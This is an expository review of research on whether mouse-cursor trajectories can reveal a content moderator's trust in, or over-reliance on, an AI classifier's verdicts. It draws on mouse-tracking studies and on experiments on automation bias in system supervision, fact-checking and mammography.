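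The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of trial apart. It used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two groups. The measurements were the cursor's position, speed and acceleration at 101 time steps. The researchers trained the classifier on nine tenths of the trials and tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every trial had been in a test set.

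The classifier was compared with simpler scores using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen trial with a colour change scores higher than a randomly chosen trial without one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The literature abbreviates both this measure and path area as AUC, but the two are unrelated.

| Information used | Area under the ROC curve |
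|---|---|
| Classifier: position, speed and acceleration | 0.87 |
| Classifier: position only | 0.87 |
| Classifier: speed only | 0.82 |
| Classifier: acceleration only | 0.67 |
| Maximum deviation | 0.81 |
| Horizontal reversals | 0.73 |
| Path area | 0.62 |
| Changes in acceleration | 0.53 |

Position detected the changes better than speed or acceleration, and adding those two made no difference. Maximum deviation, a simple score, did nearly as well as the trained classifier. Path area did surprisingly badly. Maldonado and colleagues think timing matters here, because maximum deviation gives more weight to late detours.

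Even a score of 0.81 means that, in about one comparison in five, the path without a colour change has the larger maximum deviation. This was also an easy test, because the colour changed only when the cursor was already well into its movement, so the new decision had to affect the path. A moderator who changes her mind about a post may not be moving the cursor at the time.

Maldonado and colleagues also tested their classifier on changes of decision that they had not imposed. Fifty-three people judged whether sentences such as "Cars have no wings" were true. According to one theory, readers first consider the claim that cars have wings, then switch their answer when they factor in the "no". True sentences with a negation produced an average of 3.67 horizontal reversals, against 2.22 for true sentences without one. The classifier trained on coloured frames also separated the two kinds of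 sentence, though less well than it had separated the frames. Speed and acceleration helped this time, and maximum deviation was about as good as the classifier, so the best score seems to depend on the task.

To test whether the classifier was only detecting slow decisions, the researchers took just the true and false sentences without a negation and divided the responses into fast and slow. The classifier was worse at telling these apart than at telling negated sentences from plain ones. This is some evidence that it detects more than delay, the concern van der Wel and colleagues raised about curved paths.

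The sentence experiment also shows how fragile reversal counts are. It repeated an earlier study but found about twice as many reversals. The earlier study had found 1.71 for the true negated sentences and 1.13 for the plain ones. Maldonado and colleagues attribute the difference to their software, which recorded positions at irregular intervals, and to their not smoothing the paths. A tiny wobble counts as a reversal just as a change of mind does, so a threshold such as "more than two reversals" would not carry over from one recording system to another.

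### How the set-up changes the path

The most thorough comparison of set-ups is *Design factors in mouse-tracking* by Kieslich, Schoemann and colleagues (2020). They gave the animal-sorting task to 471 people in three experiments, changing one feature of the set-up at a time. The task always contained 13 typical and 6 atypical animals, so the difference in bending between the two kinds shows how well each set-up captures the same conflict.

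The effect size in the table is the average difference within a person divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. Maximum deviation is in pixels.

| Set-up in Kieslich and colleagues | Maximum deviation, typical | Maximum deviation, atypical | Effect size | Straight paths, typical / atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | | |
| Click on the answer | 143 | 288 | 0.61 | 73% / 60% |
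| Touch the answer with the cursor | 52 | 79 | 0.36 | 84% / 81% |
| *Experiment 2* | | | | |
| Default cursor speed | 158 | 283 | 0.71 | 72% / 61% |
| Slow cursor | 73 | 151 | 0.59 | 80% / 67% |
| *Experiment 3* | | | | |
| No rule about starting | 185 | 270 | 0.54 | 62% / 49% |
| Answer within 2.5 seconds | 190 | 302 | 0.56 | 64% / 50% |
| Start moving within 0.6 seconds | 305 | 471 | 0.91 | 39% / 24% |
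| Animal appears once the cursor moves | 297 | 364 | 0.51 | 28% / 26% |

Atypical animals produced more bending in every set-up, which is reassuring. The size of the scores, however, varied enormously.

Atypical animals had a larger effect when people had to click a button to answer than when they only had to touch it with the cursor. People who have to click can move onto the wrong button, think again and cross to the other one. When touching is enough, the same movement ends the trial with a wrong answer, so people have reason to be sure before they approach. Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (93.5% and 93.1%), so Kieslich and colleagues think it more likely that the decisions were alike and only the movements expressing them differed. The index that Spivey and colleagues used in the candle experiment showed two humps for the clicking group and one for the touching group. A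 researcher could therefore support either theory of how decisions affect the hand by changing how people submit an answer.

Bending was much greater in the group that used the Windows default settings, which speed the cursor up further when the hand moves fast, than in the group that had a slower cursor without this acceleration. The effect of atypical animals wasn't reliably different between the groups. The default group averaged 158 pixels on the easy animals, slightly more than the 151 pixels that the slow-cursor group averaged on the hard ones. If two moderators have different mouse settings, a difference between their scores may not reflect a difference in how they decide.

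Moving the answer buttons slightly inward from the corners of the screen seems to matter less. People slow down towards the end to hit the buttons, but the difference in bending between easy and hard items stays much the same. The position of the item can have a larger effect. In the third experiment, the animal's name appeared 340 pixels above the start button instead of 85. With no rule about starting, people's average deviation on typical animals was 185 pixels, compared with 73 for the slow-cursor group in the second experiment. Kieslich and colleagues think that people moved straight up for longer because the name was higher. The third experiment also had a slightly faster cursor and more practice, so the name's position may not explain the whole gap. Still, moving an AI's verdict elsewhere on the moderator's screen might change her scores even if she gave it the same weight.

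### Why deciding first leaves a straight path

The rule for when to start moving had the most informative effects. In the simulation by Spivey and colleagues, the cursor's sideways distance toward the chosen answer is 2w − 1 times what it would be on a direct reach, where w is the weight of that answer. If the moderator starts moving when w is 0.6, the cursor goes 20% as far sideways, so her path begins almost straight up the middle. If she waits until w is 0.99, it goes 98% as far, so her path heads almost directly to the answer from the start, however undecided she was before she moved.

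The third experiment fits this account. When people could start whenever they liked, 49% of their paths for atypical animals were straight. When they had to start within 0.6 seconds, that share fell to 24%, and the effect size rose from 0.54 to 0.91. The animals were no harder, so people who could start freely had probably resolved a conflict before moving on some of the straight paths. Some of the extra bending had another cause, though. The share of straight paths for typical animals also fell, from 62% to 39%, presumably because people often started moving before they had finished reading or deciding.

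Requiring people to start moving early also lowered their accuracy, from 94.1% to 89.7%, and they missed the time limit on 12.4% of trials, even though they only had to read an animal's name. A moderator who had to read a paragraph could meet such a limit only by moving before she knew what the post said. A milder rule, which gave people 2.5 seconds to answer, made them faster but had no reliable effect on their cursor paths.

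An alternative is to show the item only after the cursor has begun to move. This didn't increase the effect of atypical animals, and it made about half of all paths curved whether the animal was typical or not. Much of that curvature may be the upward movement that people had to make to see the name. Scherbaum and Kieslich (2018), in *Stuck at the starting line*, used a task where an item's position on the screen can conflict with the correct answer. They had similarly found that starting with a movement left the overall effect on curvature about the same, but it made it easier to see when during the movement each influence acted on the hand. They compared two separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In *Validating mouse-tracking*, where people chose between money sooner and more money later, the starting procedure influenced the common path scores more than the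 way of answering or the position of the items did.

### From group averages to one person

Group results are repeatable if the set-up stays the same. Kieslich and colleagues used virtually identical set-ups with different participants for the clicking group in their first experiment and the default-speed group in their second. The two groups' average deviations were 143 and 158 pixels for typical animals, and 288 and 283 for atypical ones. A third group would very likely also show a larger deviation for atypical animals.

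However, this doesn't mean that a person who bends more than her colleagues today will do so tomorrow. That depends on reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them and not from noise. If each person's score is an average over n paths,

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person / n)

In an invented example, suppose people's true averages have a standard deviation of 50 pixels, and each person's paths have a standard deviation of 150 pixels around that person's average. With 6 paths per person, the reliability is 2,500 / (2,500 + 22,500/6) = 0.40. With 100 paths, it is 0.92.

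Comparing two kinds of item is harder, because both averages contain noise. One example is how much more a moderator's cursor path bends on hard posts than on easy ones. If the true difference also has a standard deviation of 50 pixels across moderators, the reliability is 0.25 with 6 paths of each kind and 0.85 with 100.

Direct evidence on reliability is thin and mixed. *The Specificity and Reliability of Conflict Adaptation* recorded cursor paths in two classic tests of conflict. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. In the flanker task, they respond to a symbol and ignore its neighbours. The study measured how far conflict on one trial changed the effect of conflict on the next. The reliability of this measure was weak or absent within each task, but people's scores on the two tasks correlated when they were based on maximum deviation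 or path area, though not on response time.

The correlation between tasks may be partly luck. In theory, two scores can't correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so scores that are mostly noise should correlate only weakly. But the measure was a difference between differences, which is unusually noisy, and a person's plain average deviation is probably more reliable.

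Other work is more encouraging. *Psychometrics of the continuous mind* (2020) used regression to estimate how strongly different influences steered the hand at each moment, and concluded that the measures were good enough for studying differences between people. In *Exploring the synthesis of mouse cursor tracking and drift diffusion modeling* (2025), four cursor measures helped to predict people's parameters in the drift diffusion model, which describes a decision as evidence building up gradually until it reaches a threshold. With few trials per person, predicting the parameters from these measures, response time and accuracy gave more stable estimates than fitting the model in the usual way. Cursor data can evidently contain some information about individuals, at least in a simple perceptual task.

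Published figures comparing the same people on different days are hard to find. So if a moderator's average deviation fell by 40 pixels between Monday and Friday, it would be hard to tell whether she had started to defer to the classifier or her scores usually vary that much.

The results from Kieslich and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a verdict on one person would be wrong. If the differences within people follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.61 means that about 73% of people have cursor paths that bend more for atypical animals than for typical ones, while 27% have paths that bend no more. Even in the best set-up, with an effect size of 0.91, the second group would be about 18%. Noise must explain some of these cases, since each person saw only six atypical animals, but an employer with a similar amount of data would have the same problem.

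A single cutoff for everyone would do no better. In the clicking group, people's averages had a standard deviation of 112 pixels for typical animals and 237 for atypical ones. An average of 250 pixels would be about one standard deviation above the mean for typical animals and slightly below the mean for atypical ones. Neither is unusual, so you couldn't tell from it which kind of animal the person had seen. Comparing each person's path with their own paths on other items would remove some of the differences between people, but it would require many items.

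It is harder still to guess from a single trial's path in the clicking group whether the animal was typical. Without seeing the path, we could always guess "typical" and be right 68% of the time, because 13 of the 19 animals were typical. If the path is straight, the chance that the animal was typical rises only to about 72%. If the path goes all the way to one button before crossing to the other, the chance that the animal was atypical rises from 32% to about 54%. But only about 12% of paths look like that, and nearly half of them come from typical animals.

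## Experiments that recorded the cursor while people received AI advice

Only two published experiments appear to have recorded cursor paths while people decided whether to take advice they believed came from an algorithm. Together they included 196 people and 6,740 decisions. Neither was designed to measure over-reliance. One tested whether cursor paths reveal how much people trust an AI, and the other examined why people react more harshly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a human's. The first is still very relevant to the moderator because its participants did something close to her job.

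### Judging tweets with a simulated AI

In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), Dechant, Poeller and colleagues asked 146 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether tweets were fit to publish. Each trial began with a tweet in the middle of the screen and a button below it. Participants read for as long as they liked and then clicked the button. The AI's suggestion appeared only after this click, in green for "publish" or red for "do not publish", and two answer buttons in matching colours appeared in the top corners. After answering, participants rated their trust in the AI's recommendation and their confidence in their own decision, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They then found out whether their answer matched the verdict of earlier raters.

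Each participant judged 20 tweets with suggestions from a simulated AI that was correct on 18 of them, and the same 20 tweets with suggestions from another that was correct on 12. The researchers told participants how accurate each AI was. All the tweets were borderline cases, which earlier raters had not clearly identified as offensive.

Dechant and colleagues expected that people who trusted the AI would start moving sooner, finish sooner and take a straighter path. To test this, they used all 5,840 trials to run a separate regression for each of nine cursor measures, which estimated how the measure varied with each predictor while the others stayed constant. The main predictors were trust, confidence, age, gender and the AI's accuracy. The coefficients below are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.1 for trust means that the measure tends to be 0.1 standard deviations higher when trust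 is one standard deviation higher.

| Cursor measure in Dechant and colleagues | Coefficient for trust | Coefficient for confidence | Variance explained by all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 0.118 | 0.169 | 8% |
| Time from start button to answer | −0.071 | −0.132 | 3% |
| Initiation time | −0.021 (not reliable) | −0.118 | 1.6% |
| Distance travelled | −0.052 | −0.046 | 0.9% |
| Maximum speed | 0.046 | 0.004 (not reliable) | 0.8% |
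| Maximum deviation | 0.010 (not reliable) | 0.013 (not reliable) | 0.1% or less |
| Path area | 0.007 (not reliable) | 0.020 (not reliable) | under 0.1% |

On trials where people trusted the AI more, they finished sooner and moved the cursor faster and over a shorter distance. Trust had no reliable link with how much the cursor's path bent, or with the other two measures, which describe how deviations along the path are distributed.

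The AI's accuracy, which the researchers controlled, predicted only one of the nine measures. People started moving slightly later with the more accurate AI (p = 0.044). With nine independent tests, there is about a one in three chance of at least one p-value this low even if accuracy has no effect, so this result probably means little.

### What a coefficient of 0.118 is worth

Mean speed had the strongest link with trust. The predictors together explained 8% of the variation in speed. If they were unrelated to one another, each one's share would be the square of its coefficient, and trust would explain less (about 1.4%) than age (3.1%) or confidence (2.9%).

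An employer would want to go the other way and infer trust from speed. Suppose that half the trials are high-trust and half are low-trust, and treat 0.118 as the correlation r between group and speed. The gap between the two groups' average speeds, measured in standard deviations, is then

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.236 / 0.993 ≈ 0.24

and the chance that a randomly chosen high-trust trial is faster than a randomly chosen low-trust one is

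Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.17) ≈ 0.57

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. In other words, speed would put the two trials in the right order 57% of the time, when tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time. This is the same statistic that Maldonado and colleagues used for forced changes of decision, where maximum deviation scored 0.81. If the employer flagged the faster half of all trials, about 55% of the flagged trials would be high-trust and 45% would be low-trust.

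The same calculation gives 54% for response time, or 60% if the employer uses response time to infer confidence instead of trust. A fast trial is thus slightly better evidence that the moderator was sure of her own judgement than that she trusted the classifier, and an employer would view those two explanations very differently. Dechant and colleagues similarly warn that researchers could mistake confidence for trust.

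Speed may also partly duplicate the measure of time. If mean speed is the distance travelled divided by the length of the whole trial, a participant who waits two seconds before moving the cursor will have a lower mean speed, however fast she then moves it.

Combining several measures could predict trust better than using one. If the four measures with a reliable link to trust were independent of one another, together they would account for about 2.4% of the variation in trust, and the 57% would rise to about 59%. But they surely overlap. *Reading Emotion From Mouse Cursor Motions* reports stronger results from combining features. Its models used 16 to 26 features of people's cursor paths in a simple choice task to predict how positive and attentive they felt, and accounted for nearly 10% to 20% of the variation among people whose data the models hadn't seen. However, the researchers had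 used music, film clips or pictures to change people's moods, and a moderator's trust in a classifier probably varies less from one post to the next.

### Why path shape showed no link with trust

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of trust on maximum deviation is narrow, from about −0.02 to 0.04, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect. Taken at face value, the interval means that a one-standard-deviation rise in trust reduced the bending of the cursor's path by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

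The results for confidence are a useful check on the set-up. In most mouse-tracking experiments, paths bend more on items that people find hard, so low confidence should have gone with larger deviations, but it didn't. The only sign of doubt in the path's shape was slightly higher kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest, when confidence was low. Even then, the predictors together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in kurtosis. The shape of the path seems to have carried very little information about doubt in this experiment, which makes the null result for trust much less informative. A good explanation of that null result should also account for the results for confidence.

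The most likely explanation is that participants read the tweet before the recording began, so many of them must have had an answer in mind when they clicked the start button. The recording then captured their reaction to the AI's suggestion, and if the AI agreed with them, they had little left to decide. In the second round, participants judged tweets they had seen before and had already gone through the answers, so some may have remembered them.

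Participants could also wait as long as they liked before moving, and so resolve any conflict before the cursor moved. Less confident people started later, but their paths didn't bend more once they moved, which fits this explanation. It probably isn't sufficient, though, because Kieslich and colleagues also let people start freely, and paths still bent more for atypical animals.

Using self-rated trust is a serious weakness. Participants gave the rating after they had answered, so it may partly reflect whether they agreed with the AI. Someone who decided that a tweet was offensive and then saw the AI label it offensive could reasonably give a high rating without having relied on the AI. This could explain the null result for trust, but not why confidence was so weakly related to the shape of the cursor's path.

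Trust might also make the cursor's path bend more in some trials and less in others. Suppose the moderator has decided to publish a post and the classifier's verdict is "remove". She should feel more torn if she trusts the classifier than if she thinks it useless, so her path should bend more. If she hasn't made up her mind, a verdict she trusts may settle her choice and straighten her path. The regressions pooled both kinds of trial, so the opposite effects could have cancelled out.

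The way the researchers scored the paths may have added noise. They calculated path area from absolute distances, so a path that curved away from the rejected answer counted the same as one that curved towards it. Participants also used their own equipment at home, and the researchers had no information about their mice or settings.

The regressions had another problem, which is that they treated the 5,840 trials as if each came from a different person. In fact each person supplied 40, and a person's trials tend to resemble one another. The standard errors are therefore probably too small, by a factor of roughly

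√(1 + (40 − 1) × a × b)

where a is the share of the variation in trust that lies between people and b is the same share for the cursor measure. If a were 0.5 and b were 0.2, the factor would be √4.9, or about 2.2. The links between trust and both distance travelled and maximum speed would then no longer be reliable, while those with mean speed and time would survive. (Mean speed would survive even if b were 0.5.)

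Standard errors that are too small produce false discoveries, so they can't explain why an effect is missing. But pooling people could hide an effect. For example, people who generally trust AI might tend to have fast mice, which exaggerate every bend, while each person's own path gets straighter when their trust rises. The two patterns could then cancel out across all the trials. Comparing each person only with themselves would avoid this.

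Dechant and colleagues didn't report the most relevant analysis, which would compare the cursor paths of participants who accepted a wrong suggestion with the paths of those who rejected it. They could have done so, because each participant received a wrong suggestion on 10 of 40 trials, for a total of 1,460. The design would also allow some comparisons of the same person on the same tweet. If the AI's errors fell on random tweets in each round, the 2 errors in one round and the 8 in the other would coincide on 2 × 8/20 = 0.8 tweets on average, leaving 10 − 2 × 0.8 = 8.4 tweets per person with a right suggestion in one round and a wrong one in the other. Memory of the first round would complicate this comparison, but it would be much closer to a test of over-reliance than a trust rating is.

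Some papers that seem to link mouse movements with trust are about whether a website can trust that the person using the mouse owns the account. Dechant and colleagues cite one example, a 2020 paper by Yi, Xiong and colleagues, *Identification of trusted interactive behavior based on mouse behavior considering web User's emotions*. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learns how each user normally moves the mouse and continuously checks current movements against that pattern. If people's movements are distinctive enough for this to work, it will be harder to compare moderators' trust by comparing their cursor paths.

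### Choosing between one's own estimate and the advice

Wohlschlegel and Jussupow (2025) set out the plan that led to the other experiment in *Cognitive Process Tracing in Algorithm Augmented Decision Making*, a chapter in the *Proceedings NeuroIS Retreat 2025*. They were interested in algorithm aversion, the tendency to react more negatively to an algorithm's error than to the same error by a human. To their knowledge, nobody had yet used methods like mouse-tracking to study the conflict people feel when deciding whether to take an algorithm's advice.

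In the planned task, participants see a grid of black and white squares and estimate what percentage of it is black. On the next screen, their own estimate is in one top corner and an adviser's is in the other, and they click the one they want to keep. They then rate their confidence, see the true percentage and rate how precise the adviser has been so far. Each person does this 18 times. For half of the participants, the adviser is supposedly an algorithm trained on such images, and for the others, a human with experience of the task.

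The researchers make up the advice in both cases. Good advice is within 5 points of the truth, and bad advice is 15 to 25 points off. Four of the first six pieces of advice are bad, because earlier research suggested that early errors lower people's opinion of an adviser the most.

This layout has an advantage over the tweet task because the two options are the participant's own estimate and the algorithm's, so the researcher knows which answers were competing when the cursor bends towards the rejected one. Suppose 35% of the grid is black, a participant guesses 40% and the algorithm estimates 60%. If she clicks "60", the researcher can see from the log that she gave up a better answer for a worse one. If she clicks "40" but her cursor first heads for "60", the advice evidently attracted her.

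A drawback is that everyone has to answer before seeing the advice, which the moderator doesn't do. The two estimates will also sometimes be almost the same. Someone choosing between her own 66 and the adviser's 68 has little reason to prefer either, so her cursor might wander. An analysis of these paths should therefore account for how far apart the two estimates were.

Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, reported a laboratory experiment in which 50 people made 900 decisions. That is 18 each, as in the plan, so the task was probably the same or very similar. When people relied on human advice, their cursor paths diverged more and their responses were slower. When they relied on algorithmic advice, the pattern was the opposite. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people revised their beliefs more when they took a human's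 advice than when they took an algorithm's, and suggest that this difference could be a source of algorithm aversion.

This is the most encouraging result so far for detecting reliance from the cursor, because it links the shape of the path to what people did. The tweet experiment, by contrast, found no link between path shape and trust. If the result holds for content moderation, a moderator who adopts the classifier's verdict should tend to move the cursor quickly and directly.

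The results call for caution because the sample is small. If 25 people had each kind of adviser, a simple comparison of the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Small experiments often miss real effects, and the effects they detect tend to look bigger than they are.

The result could also arise because the two groups took advice on different trials. Suppose that people with a human adviser take the advice on 12 of the 18 trials, while people with an algorithm, who are more averse to it, do so on only 8. Those 8 are probably the easy cases, where the advice looked obviously better than their own guess. The other group's 12 would include another 4, less clear cases, with slower and more crooked cursor paths. The averages would then differ in the way the researchers found, even if both groups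 weighed each piece of advice the same way. Ruling this out would require comparing trials on which the advice was equally tempting.

A quick, direct movement towards the algorithm's estimate is not a concern when the algorithm is closer to the truth. For oversight, the relevant comparison is between people who took bad advice and people who took good advice from the same source.

In the two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people looked for bone fractures in X-rays, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. They took longer when the advice came from the algorithm. Based on a model of the decision process, they seemed to need more evidence before deciding. They were still more hesitant about the algorithm when the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists.

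These findings don't strictly contradict those of Wohlschlegel and colleagues, which describe decisions where people relied on the advice. People might accept an algorithm's advice quickly but dismiss it slowly. The X-ray task also differs in many ways from estimating black squares. But it would be premature to assume that people generally respond faster to AI advice than to human advice.

### Advice from a crowd

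Because there is so little direct evidence, experiments that recorded the cursor during similar tasks without AI are also useful. In *Mouse Behavior as an Index of Phishing Awareness*, Yu, Taib and Chen (2019) had people sort emails and examined features such as hovering and slow movement as possible signs that participants were alert to phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that pose as genuine ones. The task is much like the moderator's, which suggests recording the cursor while she reads as well as when she moves it to the answer. But the study can't show how advice affects the cursor, because participants judged the emails without any advice.

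Research on "social proof" is more useful here. A social-proof nudge displays what other people supposedly chose, to steer the viewer towards the same choice. Like a classifier's verdict, it puts somebody else's answer on the screen while the person is deciding. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* (Venema, Kroese and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a nudge makes people's cursor paths bend less.

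In the first study, 255 people recruited online classified colours as blue or green. Most were clearly one or the other, but seven were shades of turquoise that could be either. One group worked without a nudge. The other two saw a bar at the top of the screen showing the supposed answers of earlier participants. For the turquoise shades, the bar favoured blue in one group and green in the other.

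Without the bar, maximum deviation averaged 144 for the turquoise shades and 121 for the clear colours, an effect size of 0.46. So here, unlike in the tweet experiment, paths bent more when people were uncertain. The bar made no reliable difference to maximum deviation, but about half of the people shown it later said they hadn't noticed it. When Venema and colleagues left these people out, the averages for the turquoise shades were 115 and 122 in the groups with the bar and 144 in the group without it, a difference that was still not quite reliable (p = 0.069). Even that comparison is biased, because the researchers couldn't identify and remove the people in the group without a bar who would have missed it.

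The second study used decisions that people were likely to find uncomfortable. Ninety-seven students and others, none of them vegetarian, accepted or rejected 100 supermarket products, 40 of which contained meat. They then judged 100 similar products while seeing a bar that supposedly showed earlier participants' choices. For every meat product, the bar showed that 82% had rejected it.

| Meat products in Venema and colleagues' second study | Without the bar | With the bar |
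|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation | 86 | 77 |
| Response time | 1,541 ms | 1,379 ms |
| Products accepted | 30.7% | 28.1% |

The paths were reliably straighter with the bar. A rough conversion from the published test gives an effect size of about 0.3 for maximum deviation and about 0.45 for response time. If the differences within people follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would have straighter paths with the bar and 67% would respond faster. About 38% of people would therefore not have straighter paths when a recommendation appeared, even in a laboratory with 40 meat products in each part.

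The bigger problem is that everyone did the part without the bar first. By the time the bar appeared, they had already judged 100 products and could have become faster and more direct through practice. A second group doing the two parts in the opposite order would have shown how much of the change was due to practice.

The change in people's paths also didn't match the change in their choices. Overall, the bar had no reliable effect on how much meat people accepted. It had more influence on people who had said beforehand that they felt conflicted about eating meat, and they accepted less of it. But the straightening of the paths didn't depend reliably on how conflicted people were. Many participants would have rejected most of the meat products anyway, so the bar may only have confirmed a choice they were already making. Similarly, a moderator's paths could get straighter after her employer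 introduces a classifier, even if the classifier changes none of her decisions.

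## What straight and curved paths say about reliance

Suppose the classifier's verdict is "remove" and the moderator moves her cursor straight to the "remove" button and clicks it. She probably wasn't torn between the two answers while her hand was moving. But she might have read the post carefully and concluded that it was a threat, or she might have read only the verdict. Either way, she would have had no reason to choose "publish", so the path should look the same.

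The table shows what this reasoning implies for the other things that could have happened before she clicked. Accepting means clicking the classifier's answer, and rejecting means clicking the other one.

| State of mind | If she accepts | If she rejects | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the post and was sure | She agreed with the verdict | She saw that the verdict was wrong | Straight |
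| Didn't check | She took the verdict on faith | She dismissed the verdict out of habit | Straight |
| Looked but misread | She missed an error | She saw an error that wasn't there | Straight |
| Was torn while moving | She saw a problem and deferred | She saw a problem and nearly deferred | Bent towards the answer she didn't click |
| Decided before moving | Any of these reasons | Any of these reasons | Straight |

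A bend in the cursor's path toward accepting may therefore show that the moderator deferred despite her doubts. The log records this as plain agreement, so an employer could use the bend to identify such posts and send them to a second moderator. A straight path is much less useful because it fits both well-founded agreement and agreement without any checking, the two cases an employer most wants to tell apart.

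Rejections have the same problem, and they matter because people also turn down good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer only about half the time. If the moderator goes straight to "publish" when the verdict is "remove", she may have understood the joke, or she may overrule the classifier whenever she is in a bad mood. A path that heads for "remove" and then turns to "publish" is more informative because it suggests she was about to accept the verdict and something stopped her.

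### Bends as a sign of giving in

Nobody seems to have shown directly that paths bend when people defer to an AI they doubt. The closest analogue may be an experiment on broken promises, *Distinct Patterns of Cognitive Conflict Dynamics in Promise Keepers and Promise Breakers* (Calluso, Saulin and colleagues, 2018). It analysed data from 47 students, who first promised either "always" or "sometimes" to share money with an anonymous investor. A student whom the investor trusted then held 10 units of real money and moved the cursor to "yes" or "no" to say whether the investor would get half.

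Among students who had promised "always", paths curved strongly on average when they broke the promise but not when they kept it. The 23 students who never broke a promise had straight paths, while those who sometimes did had curved paths whichever answer they chose, as if the other answer always tempted them.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect a moderator's misgivings, because a student who takes the money while feeling that she shouldn't is in a somewhat similar position to a moderator who clicks "remove" while suspecting that the post is harmless. Calluso and colleagues suggest that the promise keepers' paths were straight because the money didn't tempt them. But these students also knew before they clicked the start button that the investor had trusted them, so anyone who had resolved to keep every promise had nothing left to decide. A moderator who has resolved to accept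 every verdict would produce the same straight paths.

### Looking without noticing

How useful a sign of doubt is depends on how often people who accept wrong advice have noticed a problem with it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came close to measuring this. They had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and the student had to order the right repair. The readings needed to check the diagnosis, such as tank levels and flow rates, appeared for 10 seconds when the student clicked on them, so the log recorded which ones each student opened.

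In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 without it. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it could fail and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. This was clear over-reliance, because 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

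Seven of those 18 students had skipped at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong. They might have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, but the timing suggests they mostly didn't take in what was on the screen. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit. Students who followed the aid spent about as long as usual.

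The second experiment investigated this more directly, with 88 new students. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

| Why the student accepted the wrong diagnosis | Students | Path the cursor should have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hadn't opened all the necessary readings | 6 | Straight |
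| Had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly | 4 | Straight |
| Knew that the readings contradicted the aid | 1 | Bent |

Three of the four students who couldn't report the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although the screen had shown a much lower value. By contrast, 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. The student who knew about the contradiction couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid.

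If the reasoning in the first table is right, a cursor recording would have given no warning about 10 of these 11 errors. One exception in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Students may also have underreported deference, because a student who had just ignored a contradiction might prefer to say she hadn't seen it.

The balance between not checking and not noticing probably varies widely too. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar tasks, in which 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those people hadn't checked properly.

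People given modern AI advice also seem to look at the evidence without noticing errors. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, four of which the AI got wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then either used the verdict or asked for more research. Although 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, participants used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and 73.4% of the right ones.

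Many people most likely opened all the evidence and still accepted a wrong verdict. For the other 36% of participants to account for all of these errors, they would have had to use 99% of the wrong verdicts they saw. Opening more of the evidence didn't clearly help, either. When the AI gave no real explanation, 83% of people opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received explanations. The three groups used wrong verdicts at rates of 36%, 32% and 39%, respectively, which weren't reliably different.

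Opening a document doesn't mean reading it, so eye-tracking should give a better idea of what people examined. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 10 experienced readers of mammograms in the British breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with an AI that marked suspicious regions. Of the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers caught a median of 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Yet their eyes stopped on the images almost as often with the AI (0.44 times per second) as without it (0.47).

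Over-reliance may not explain the whole drop. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms, and the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Following the marks should have led them to raise more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy breast scan with three false marks, on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI but only two did with it. Perhaps readers had become more reluctant to raise any alarm by the second round, which would also have made them miss more cancers.

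Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. A general habit of looking less doesn't easily explain this, since readers couldn't know in advance which suggestions were wrong.

Looking at less of an image isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area with AI support, compared with 11.1% without it, but they spent longer on the abnormal region (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and detected cancer more accurately.

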